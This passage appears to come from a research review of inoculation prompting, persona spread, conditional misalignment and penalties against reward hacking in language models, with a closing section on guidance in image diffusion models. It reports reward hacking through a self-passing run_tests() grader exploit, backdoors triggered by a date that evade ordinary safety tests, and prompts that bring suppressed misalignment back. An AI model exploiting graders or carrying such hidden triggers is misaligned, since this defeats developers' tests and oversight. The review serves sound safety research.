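They compared the three adapters with inoculation prompting, preventative steering and two other methods. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the directions that represent the trait from the model's activations during training, so the model can't use them. KL regularization penalizes changes to the model's responses to neutral questions, which limits how far any new behavior spreads.

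The nine setups used models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and combined different wanted and unwanted traits. In one setup, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment from dangerous advice about extreme sports. The researchers trained the inoculation adapter on general conversations rewritten to be misaligned, not on sports advice. Across six setups, adapters trained on unrelated data like this worked about as well as adapters trained on the task's own questions.

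No method was best at both suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The table gives the average pattern for the adapters.

| Method | Suppression of the unwanted trait | Retention of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | Very strong | Lower than with prompting or steering |
| Gated adapter | Stronger than steering | Similar to steering |
| Complementary-gated adapter | Similar to steering | Similar to training without a defense |

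Concept ablation and KL regularization gave worse combinations on average, and KL regularization was the worst overall. The complementary-gated adapter also produced less coherent responses than the other two adapters.

The researchers favored the alternatives by reporting the best of three penalty sizes for KL regularization in each setup and, in the four setups with emergent misalignment, the best of three versions of prompting and steering. The adapters still had the best averages, but results differed greatly between setups. The confidence intervals were too wide to establish how much better the adapters were than prompting or steering, or whether the advantage would hold elsewhere.

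Adapters helped most in three setups where prompts couldn't produce the unwanted trait, and the evidence there is clearer. In the first, the model trained on French text in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". The wanted trait was speaking French and the unwanted one was using the cipher. All three adapters let the model learn French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw a French word in plain form during this training. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned the cipher.

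The second setup paired hate speech with writing in capitals, using a model that refused to produce hate speech when prompted. The adapters suppressed the hate speech, but inoculation prompting did not. The third paired sycophancy with capitals in a base model, and only the adapters suppressed the sycophancy even partially. Preventative steering performed well in two of the three setups, so a developer who can get a suitable vector may not need an adapter.

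Riché and colleagues also found that fewer unrelated prompts could bring back the unwanted trait after training with plain adapters. But losing the wanted trait can be a serious problem. Africa and Holmes tested an inoculation adapter on three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, using dangerous sports advice that included historical background, the trait they wanted to keep. The adapter made misalignment harder to bring back with a prompt in two of the models, but it erased the historical background.

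## How behavior learned under one prompt spreads to other prompts

Inoculation prompting relies on an unwanted trait staying tied to the training prompt while the wanted traits carry over to ordinary use. Training a model to play a persona similarly relies on the persona's habits staying tied to its prompt. But behavior learned under one prompt can spread to conversations without it, and a trait that seemed to be gone can return under a prompt that resembles the training prompt.

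### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit spread in released models. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". During reinforcement learning, a special reward encouraged this style only in responses generated under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI later audited the training and found that in 76.2% of datasets, this reward favored responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other responses to the same problem.

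Responses with the Nerdy persona made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the rate per response was about 78 times as high with the persona as without it. Despite this concentration, mentions without the Nerdy prompt grew during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. A developer who tracked only the prompt-induced shift would have missed this spread, because the log-ratio between the two rates stays the same if both double.

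The habit also spread through reused data. The company had fine-tuned later models on responses from earlier ones, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In March 2026 the company withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The company added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. It is unclear how far the habit would have spread without the reused data.

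### Distance from the default persona

A model's default persona is the character it shows without a system prompt, usually a helpful assistant. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this persona influences what the model does under other prompts. If a training prompt produces a character close to the default, training changes something that all prompts share, and the new behavior spreads. Training under a prompt that produces a very different character mostly changes that character.

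The idea came partly from a test in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept every harmful request. When they added a system prompt with instructions to refuse such requests, the model still accepted 26.2% of them. The original model accepted none under the same prompt.

For the main experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's answer to a math problem, and reward hacking. They trained a separate model for each behavior under each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 models in all. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to descriptions of an angel, a merchant and an artificial being made by alchemy. Their measure of how little a behavior spread is:

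narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Narrowness is how often a behavior appears under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, leaving out prompts that ask for the behavior. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. Reward hacking learned under the same prompt had a narrowness of −0.5 points, so it was about as common under other prompts as under the training prompt.

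Before any fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt and again without a system prompt, and averaged the activations at the last input token in each case. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between a prompt's average and the average without a system prompt.

Prompts further from the default produced narrower behavior. Averaged over the four behaviors, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few unusual prompts may account for part of the relationship.

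Zhao and colleagues say that distance can help rank training prompts by how narrow their results will be, but can't predict how far a given behavior will spread. The correlation was stronger for some behaviors than others. The researchers tested only fixed system prompts, and a context that builds up over a long conversation may work differently.

Narrowness is a difference in percentage points, so it can be high even when a habit is rare but growing under other prompts, as happened at OpenAI. One of the 15 prompts was the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, and goblin mentions learned under it had a narrowness of 61.9 points. That is strong containment by this measure, but the mentions could still have been growing under other prompts.

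The researchers then tested which parts of the input the learned behavior depended on. They used activation patching, which replaces some of the fine-tuned model's activations with those of the original model. If the behavior becomes rarer, the fine-tuned model was relying on the replaced activations. They patched one layer at a time, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are the same under every prompt.

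In models with narrow goblin habits, patching the system prompt greatly reduced goblin mentions, while patching the start of the reply did little. The model trained as a helpful assistant showed the opposite pattern. For reward hacking learned under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the start of the reply at one middle layer lowered the rate from 72% to 46%. These results fit the idea of a shared persona, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that a model learns to rely on its training prompt when that prompt is distinctive enough to be useful.

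### Changing the distance

The correlation alone can't show that distance affects spread, so the researchers changed the distance with an earlier stage of training. In one set of experiments, they trained a model on a behavior first without a system prompt, then under another prompt. Narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8 when both stages taught goblin mentions, and from 51.0 to 5.8 when both taught reward hacking.

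Much of that drop occurred because the first stage had already taught the behavior under every prompt. Reward hacking under other prompts was 64.5% after the first stage and rose only to 71.0% after the second. The rise for goblins was larger, from 46.4% to 68.0%. Pairs of different behaviors are better evidence. After a first stage on goblins, sycophancy learned in the second stage had a narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7, and the goblin training had moved the second-stage prompts closer to the default persona.

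In another set of experiments, the researchers used 8,000 web texts to train the model to respond under a persona prompt as it would without one. This is context distillation in reverse, since the student has the prompt instead of the teacher. The model later learned behaviors under the nerdy mentor prompt, and the table shows how narrow they were. In the last row, the first stage used two unrelated personas.

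| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor matched to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo matched to amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the mentor to the default persona made all three behaviors spread more, and had a larger effect than matching the mentor to any other persona. This is the best evidence that distance matters. But goblin mentions stayed mostly confined even with almost no distance left. The unrelated training in the last row barely changed the distance, yet it lowered narrowness by 9 points for sycophancy and raised it by 7.5 for reward hacking, so the smaller differences in the table may mean little. The researchers also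 used the idea to design persona-preserving regularization, which penalizes changes to what the model does under its default prompt.

Spread from one subject to another may be easier to predict. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models showed a persona inside and outside the subject they had trained on. After a probit transformation, which converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, the results for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes fell near a single line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so these changes reduced spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. For unsafe behavior, training only the later layers kept learning strong in the training subject and produced less misalignment elsewhere.

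### Conditional misalignment

A trait tied to its training prompt is still in the model, and other inputs may bring it out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that pass standard tests but become misaligned when the input contains cues from their training data. They found this behavior after three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

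To test the first remedy, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. A system prompt telling it to format its answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. With that prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

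The topic of a question can also be the cue. In another mixture, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training on this mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. A GPT-4o model trained first on only insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt. That was still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

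After inoculation, even prompts for good behavior can bring the misalignment back. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers under the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

The results also depend heavily on the inoculation prompt and on chance. One dataset mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked to use that format. The researchers then trained ten models under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven gave that name in at most 1% of responses, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the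 inoculation prompt returned. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it up to 90% of the time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

A second inoculation prompt, which called for an answer that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

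These experiments used responses that the trained model hadn't written. Production reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own responses, so Dubiński and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write its own training data, obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the trained model gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

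### Traits tied to a fixed prompt

Prompts other than inoculation prompts can also make a trait depend on their presence. In *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and Warncke call a trait conditional on a pattern if it is much stronger with that pattern than with varied prompts that lack it. Across seven setups, they found that training with a fixed prompt unrelated to the data could also suppress some traits when that prompt was removed. In some cases, training under one neutral prompt and testing under another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment.

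Inoculation looks more effective than it is because an inoculated model is trained under one prompt and tested under another, while the model it is compared with often has the same prompt both times. Part of the measured benefit therefore comes from the change of prompt rather than from what the inoculation prompt means. The size of that part varies, since Grant and colleagues got almost no protection from prompts made of random factual sentences.

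### Predicting which prompts bring a trait back

Developers can't test every prompt, so it would help to know which ones are risky. A prompt's wording is an unreliable guide. For example, "You write secure code" can bring out misalignment in a model inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", although the two prompts have little in common.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) instead compared the prompts' effects inside the model. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice, using the "malicious, evil" prompt as the inoculation prompt. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned responses 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

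For each test prompt, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer. They then computed the cosine similarity of these activations to the average activations on the inoculated training examples. The table shows how well this similarity ranked prompts by how strongly they brought the trait back. For comparison, it also shows how similar each test prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt, as measured by a separate text model. In the second setting, the suppressed trait was writing in capital letters.

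| Trait and model | Rank correlation, activations | Rank correlation, text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

It makes sense that text similarity fails for capitals. A prompt that forbids capital letters is close in wording and topic to one that requires them, but it should have the opposite effect on the model.

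As with the default persona, a learned behavior tends to appear where the model's activations resemble those from training. Zhao and colleagues take their measurement before fine-tuning, so it could help a developer choose a training prompt. Kwon and colleagues' measurement requires the finished model, and could help a developer decide which prompts to test first. Their results don't show that the similarity causes the trait to return, and they cover two traits in one family of models.

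### Using an invented token as the training context

If ordinary prompts share too much with an inoculation prompt, a developer could try a training context that shares nothing with them. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new, meaningless token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They gave the token a meaning by midtraining the model on about 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in a special mode named by the token and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode.

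Without the token in its prompt, the finished model gave risky advice 21% of the time and was misaligned 17% of the time on six other tests. A model with the same system prompts but no midtraining gave risky advice 49% of the time and was misaligned 41% of the time on the other tests. The wanted traits, such as answering in German, still spread to prompts without the token.

The researchers then added a few ordinary words to the test prompt. None of these prompts contained the token.

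| System prompt | Risky advice | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave 0% and 2%. The word "quarantine" therefore undid almost all of the protection. Midtraining had taught the model the token's meaning by describing it in ordinary language, and ordinary-language descriptions could then have the same effect as the token.

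Models gave risky advice less often after ordinary inoculation prompting with 64 rewordings of the prompt than after the new method, and showed about the same amount of other misalignment. The new method did better in one reinforcement learning experiment, which rewarded only dangerous advice. Its best set of documents kept misalignment low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when the reward also covered formatting instructions, misalignment came to depend partly on whether the question contained such instructions.

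The method is also hard to tune. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised the rate of risky advice from 26% to 38%, and the same recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model.

### Adding clean examples under other prompts

When every training example has the inoculation prompt, the model gets no examples of how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* tests a remedy called stratified inoculation prompting, for data in which most examples show both a wanted and an unwanted trait. The method requires a small set of clean examples that show only the wanted trait. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of training.

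The mixed examples keep the inoculation prompt, while the clean examples get four kinds of prompts: neutral instructions, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and explicit instructions to reject the inoculation prompt.

The table shows how strongly the unwanted trait appeared, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six kinds of test prompt that didn't ask for it. Both inoculated models trained on the same 5% of clean examples. The last column is for a model trained on a full-sized dataset of clean examples, which a developer in this position wouldn't have.

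| Unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | All clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

The stratified version did better for every trait. It also reduced emergent misalignment from 28.5% to 12.6% after training on the financial data, from 11.0% to 2.1% after the sports data, and from 29.3% to 10.6% after the medical data. Extra exposure to clean examples explains only part of this. When the researchers repeated the clean examples just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on them, the unwanted traits appeared more under other prompts.

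Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt were still a problem. In all three harmful-advice setups, the highest scores came from test prompts with the same sentence structure as the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice" after inoculation with "You give reckless financial advice".

A developer who has a clean subset could also train on that subset alone. On a scale where 0 is the untrained model and 1 is a fully trained reference, a single pass through the clean 5% gave, on average, the same leakage of the unwanted trait as stratified inoculation (0.12) but much less of the wanted trait (0.56 compared with 0.97). Repeating the clean examples about 20 times cut leakage to 0.05 and raised the wanted trait to 0.91, still slightly below stratified inoculation. However, repetition caused a serious problem in the financial setup, where a validity check rejected 287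 of 600 responses.

The method also depends on identifying clean examples correctly. Leakage rose substantially when responses with the unwanted trait were placed under the ordinary prompts, while placing clean responses under the inoculation prompt did little harm. A developer who is unsure whether a response is clean should therefore place it under the inoculation prompt. The experiments introduced these errors at random, but a real classifier would be more likely to miss subtle cases and might consistently miss the same kind.

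Stratified inoculation doesn't remove the trait either. With the inoculation prompt back in place, the model trained against capital letters scored 90.6 out of 100 for using them. Replacing some of the mixed responses under that prompt with clean ones reduced the unwanted traits roughly in proportion to the share replaced, but much of each trait remained even at 50%, the highest share tested. The researchers also tied the traits to a password in the inoculation prompt, so that the prompt had much less effect without the password. A company could then delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model.

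## Penalties that preserve prompt-related behavior during reinforcement learning

When reinforcement learning teaches a model something unwanted, a developer can penalize changes to behavior that should stay the same. The usual penalty covers everything the model writes during training. Two methods from late 2026 use prompts to narrow what the penalty covers. One preserves the model's behavior under its default prompt, and the other preserves the difference that a prompt makes to the model's behavior.

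### What the usual penalty leaves open

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which training maximizes:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference is often the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model may learn to produce responses that exploit errors in the reward.

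KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, but not in which direction. In the running example, the unprompted model agrees with false statements 60% of the time and corrects them 39.9% of the time. A trained model that agrees 85% of the time and one that corrects 67% of the time are both about 0.15 nats from the unprompted model, so they get the same penalty. If the reward favors agreement, the penalty limits how far the model moves toward agreement but doesn't redirect it.

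*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on an AI judge's scores, with no penalty and with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the models hacked the reward to a similar degree at every weight.

A strong penalty can also do harm. In one case from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was reducing the share of hacks among accepted answers, but raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the model close to its original mix of honest and hacked answers, which helps only if training would have made the mix worse.

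### Preserving behavior under the default prompt

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues introduced persona-preserving regularization, which trains a model under one prompt and penalizes changes under another. It follows from their finding that habits spread more widely when a model learns them under a prompt close to its default persona. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss is:

loss = ordinary loss under the training prompt + KL(original model ‖ trained model) under the default prompt

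The default prompt has no added system message. The penalty doesn't apply to responses under the training prompt, so the model can change freely under that prompt as long as its behavior under the default prompt stays the same.

The researchers tested the penalty on goblin mentions and reward hacking, both of which had spread widely to other prompts after training under "You are a helpful assistant". In Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Reward hacking fell from 69.5% to 10.7% under other prompts and rose from 69.0% to 74.2% under the training prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty cut reward hacking under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5%. Mixing in the original model's responses to the default prompt worked about as well as computing the KL divergence.

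In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty limits when a habit appears but doesn't remove it. The researchers also used it to build better backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger is present. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with triggers such as a particular date. The penalty cut misalignment without the trigger from 28–49% to below 5%, and left it at about 60% or more with the trigger. A model trained this way could pass ordinary safety tests more easily than one trained without the penalty.

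For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues reverse the direction of the KL divergence:

loss = reinforcement learning loss under the training prompt + w × KL(trained model ‖ original model) under the default prompt

The trained model writes responses without a system prompt, and the penalty compares the trained and original models' probabilities on that text. Reverse KL is much more sensitive to new behavior than forward KL. Suppose the original model uses an exploit in one response out of 10,000, and the trained model uses it in half. If we count only whether a response uses the exploit, forward KL is about 0.7 nats and reverse KL is about 3.9.

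The same calculation suggests how a penalty could block an exploit but still let a model improve. Raising the share of correct solutions from 38% to 44% takes only about 0.0075 nats, roughly one five-hundredth of what the exploit takes. This estimate leaves out changes in how the model words its answers, which a real KL penalty also counts.

### A coding task with an exploitable grader

To test the penalty, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Each problem included a note that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. Because of a flaw in the grader, the model could get the same reward as for a correct solution by defining its own run_tests() that ran without an error, even if the function was empty.

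The training prompt described an expert Python programmer and called for correct, efficient code. The researchers tested each model on held-out problems under that prompt and three others: no system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and an instruction to solve problems normally and "not resort to reward hacking". They counted a response as a hack only if it defined a function that passed itself and gave a wrong solution. The tables show averages over three training runs.

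| Accuracy | Programmer prompt | No system prompt | Helpful assistant | Hacking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 45.4% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| Usual KL penalty | 40.7% | 42.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 40.0% | 39.6% | 37.8% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 45.1% | 42.7% | 44.9% |

| Hacking rate | Programmer prompt | No system prompt | Helpful assistant | Hacking forbidden |
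|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.8% | 41.8% | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| Usual KL penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 23.3% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After ordinary training, the model hacked in more than half of its responses even when the prompt forbade it, so a developer couldn't have fixed the model by adding an instruction.

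The usual KL penalty also eliminated hacking, but the new penalty led to higher accuracy. With both penalties weighted at 0.05, average accuracy over the four prompts rose from 39.5% before training to 40.3% with the usual penalty and 44.2% with the new one. The usual penalty probably limited learning because it applied to the same responses the model was learning from.

The evidence for this advantage is much weaker than the evidence on hacking. The test set had 150 problems, so a difference of four points is about six problems, and results varied by several points between runs. The researchers also report results for the usual penalty at only one weight, and a smaller weight might have stopped the hacking with less loss of accuracy. They tried weights from 0.01 to 1 for their own penalty. Hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the four test prompts at all of these weights, but much of the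 accuracy gain was lost at large weights.

Inoculation prompting did poorly on both measures. Its training prompt described a flaw in the grader and told the model that exploiting this flaw would earn full marks. A model with that information can get the full reward without solving anything, which may be why accuracy hardly improved. The hacking rate without a system prompt also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

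### Why hacking fell under the training prompt too

In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty left reward hacking intact under the training prompt. In reinforcement learning, hacking almost disappeared even under the training prompt, although the penalty applied only to responses without a system prompt.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the model is exposed to the behavior. Fine-tuning examples demonstrate the hack, so the model learns it regardless of the penalty's effects elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a hack by chance before the reward can reinforce it. If the penalty makes hacks less likely under every prompt, the model may rarely produce one.

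The size of the experiment makes this plausible. Each run sampled about 51,000 responses. If one response in 10,000 used the exploit, it would appear about five times per run, and even a slightly lower rate could leave too few examples for the model to learn it.

The hypothesis is still untested. One test would be to start from a model that already hacks. The penalty would then have to counteract frequent rewards for hacking, so it should have much less effect under the training prompt. It should also offer less protection when an exploit is easy to find.

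*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* gives separate evidence that it matters where a penalty applies. Its method, prompt KL regularization, penalizes differences between the trained and original models' next-token predictions on the prompt, but not on the response. On three tasks, it kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer or reduce hacking. These results suggest that a model learns to hack partly by changing how it represents the task before it starts to answer.

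### Guidance in image generators

Conditional Contrast Regularization (CCR) comes from work on diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it over a series of steps. At each step, the model predicts how the noisy image should change, given the user's prompt.

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect on these predictions. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, developers randomly remove the prompt from some training examples, so the model learns to predict both with and without one. During generation, they combine the two predictions:

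guided prediction = unprompted + s × (prompted − unprompted)

At s = 1, this is the ordinary prompted prediction. Higher values of s exaggerate the prompt's effect. For example, if the unprompted prediction is (1, 1) and the prompted one is (3, 1), the difference is (2, 0). Setting s to 1.5 then gives (4, 1).

By Bayes' rule, the difference points in the direction that makes the image better evidence for the prompt. It is therefore the image version of the prompt-induced shift, log p(image | prompt) − log p(image). In one model, a guidance scale of 1.5 improved a standard measure of distance to real images from 9.62 to 2.27.

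Guidance requires two predictions at every step, so developers often leave it out during reinforcement learning. Training can raise the reward enough that the model seems not to need guidance, but the images may lack qualities that guidance would have provided.

### Measuring whether training keeps the prompt's direction

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, treat guidance and reinforcement learning as two changes to the same prediction. The guidance change is the original model's prompted prediction minus its unprompted one. The learned change is the trained model's prompted prediction minus the original model's prompted one. Their projection coefficient measures how much of the guidance change the learned change contains:

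projection coefficient = (learned change · guidance change) ÷ (length of guidance change)²

If guidance is (2, 0) and the learned change is (−0.5, 3), the coefficient is (−0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0) ÷ 4 = −0.25. Training has moved the prediction slightly against guidance and a long way in an unrelated direction. A learned change of (3, 0.5) has the same length but a coefficient of 1.5, so a penalty based only on distance would be the same for both.

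The researchers average the coefficient over the denoising steps and many prompts. When they trained the Z-Image model on four rewards with an ordinary KL penalty, the coefficient ended between −0.17 and −0.30.

To test whether direction affects image quality, they took a model trained on one of these rewards and rotated its learned change during generation without changing its length. In the example, rotating (−0.5, 3) to 60 degrees from guidance gives about (1.5, 2.6), which raises the coefficient to 0.76.

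The model's learned change was at about 93.5 degrees to guidance on average, close to a right angle, so it was mostly unrelated to guidance rather than opposed to it. Rotating the change toward guidance made images clearer and more faithful to the prompt. Rotating it well past 90 degrees quickly made them worse, and some no longer showed what the prompt described. But every rotation tested lowered the reward. Because the best direction for the reward was not the best for other aspects of quality, the researchers wanted to balance the two during training.

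### The CCR loss

CCR adds a second loss to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which already includes a small KL penalty. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model being trained predicts the finished image from a noisy one.
2. The developer adds fresh noise to that prediction.
3. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the finished image from this new noisy version, once with the prompt and once without. The developer subtracts the second prediction from the first and rescales the difference to a standard size.
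4. The target is the trained model's prediction plus this difference. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target.

The total is:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × CCR loss

CCR's loss isn't zero when the model is unchanged, even though Zheng and colleagues describe CCR as preserving the original model's structure. Suppose the prediction is (1, 1) and the rescaled difference is (1, 0), so the target is (2, 1). If training moves the prediction to (1.2, 1) and the difference stays the same, the target moves to (2.2, 1), which is just as far away as before. The loss therefore keeps pushing the model in the direction of the prompt's effect, and only the reinforcement learning loss can counteract this push. In this respect, CCR is more like training a prompt's effect into the weights than like penalizing change.

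The second round of noise in step 2 keeps the comparison close to what the model currently produces. When the researchers instead took the difference at the original noisy image, the model copied more of the guidance direction, with a final projection coefficient of 0.61 compared with 0.30, but the balance between reward and quality was worse.

### Results on reward and image quality

The table compares CCR with an ordinary KL penalty on Z-Image. GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers and colors. PickScore and HPSv2.1 predict human preferences, and the last row combines these two with a third measure. The prompt-following and visual-quality scores come from separate automatic tests.

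| Training reward | Reward, KL | Reward, CCR | Prompt following, KL | Prompt following, CCR | Visual quality, KL | Visual quality, CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.938 | 0.960 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 67.6 | 74.7 |
| PickScore | 0.842 | 0.830 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 65.7 | 73.8 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.377 | 0.367 | 80.4 | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| Combined | 1.456 | 1.431 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 72.1 | 75.3 |

CCR improved both quality scores in every case. The reward rose slightly for GenEval and fell by 1% to 3% in the other three cases. If the reward is a flawed proxy, a clear gain on other measures probably justifies a small loss of reward.

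Increasing the KL penalty's weight a hundredfold didn't give the same benefit. With GenEval, it raised prompt following to 83.3, about the same as CCR, but lowered visual quality to 64.7. With HPSv2.1, it lowered both the reward and visual quality.

One reason may be that the KL penalty held the model close to a poor reference. The original Z-Image scored 0.258 on GenEval without guidance and 0.667 with strong guidance. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) avoids this problem by using the guided original model as the reference. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026) penalizes changes to the combined prediction that guidance uses, but lets the prompted and unprompted parts change together. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare CCR with either approach, so CCR's lead over KL penalties might shrink against a better reference.

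Doubling CCR's weight lowered the prompt-following score from 86.8 to 76.2 with the combined reward, below the 78.5 that the original model scored without guidance. At the recommended weight and with the same reward, a measure of fine detail reached 2,063, compared with 1,279 for the original model with strong guidance. This suggests that CCR adds something to the model as well as preserving what was there. More detail isn't always an improvement, and human ratings would help show whether people prefer the result.

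CCR helped Qwen-Image more than SD3.5-Medium. On Qwen-Image, it raised the visual-quality score from 66.0 to 72.3, while the reward fell from 0.947 to 0.933. On SD3.5-Medium, ordinary training already kept the projection coefficient positive.

### The same idea in language models

Nobody appears to have tested CCR on a language model. The closest related method is GCPO, which Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*. They applied it to image generators and to models that give text answers to questions about images.

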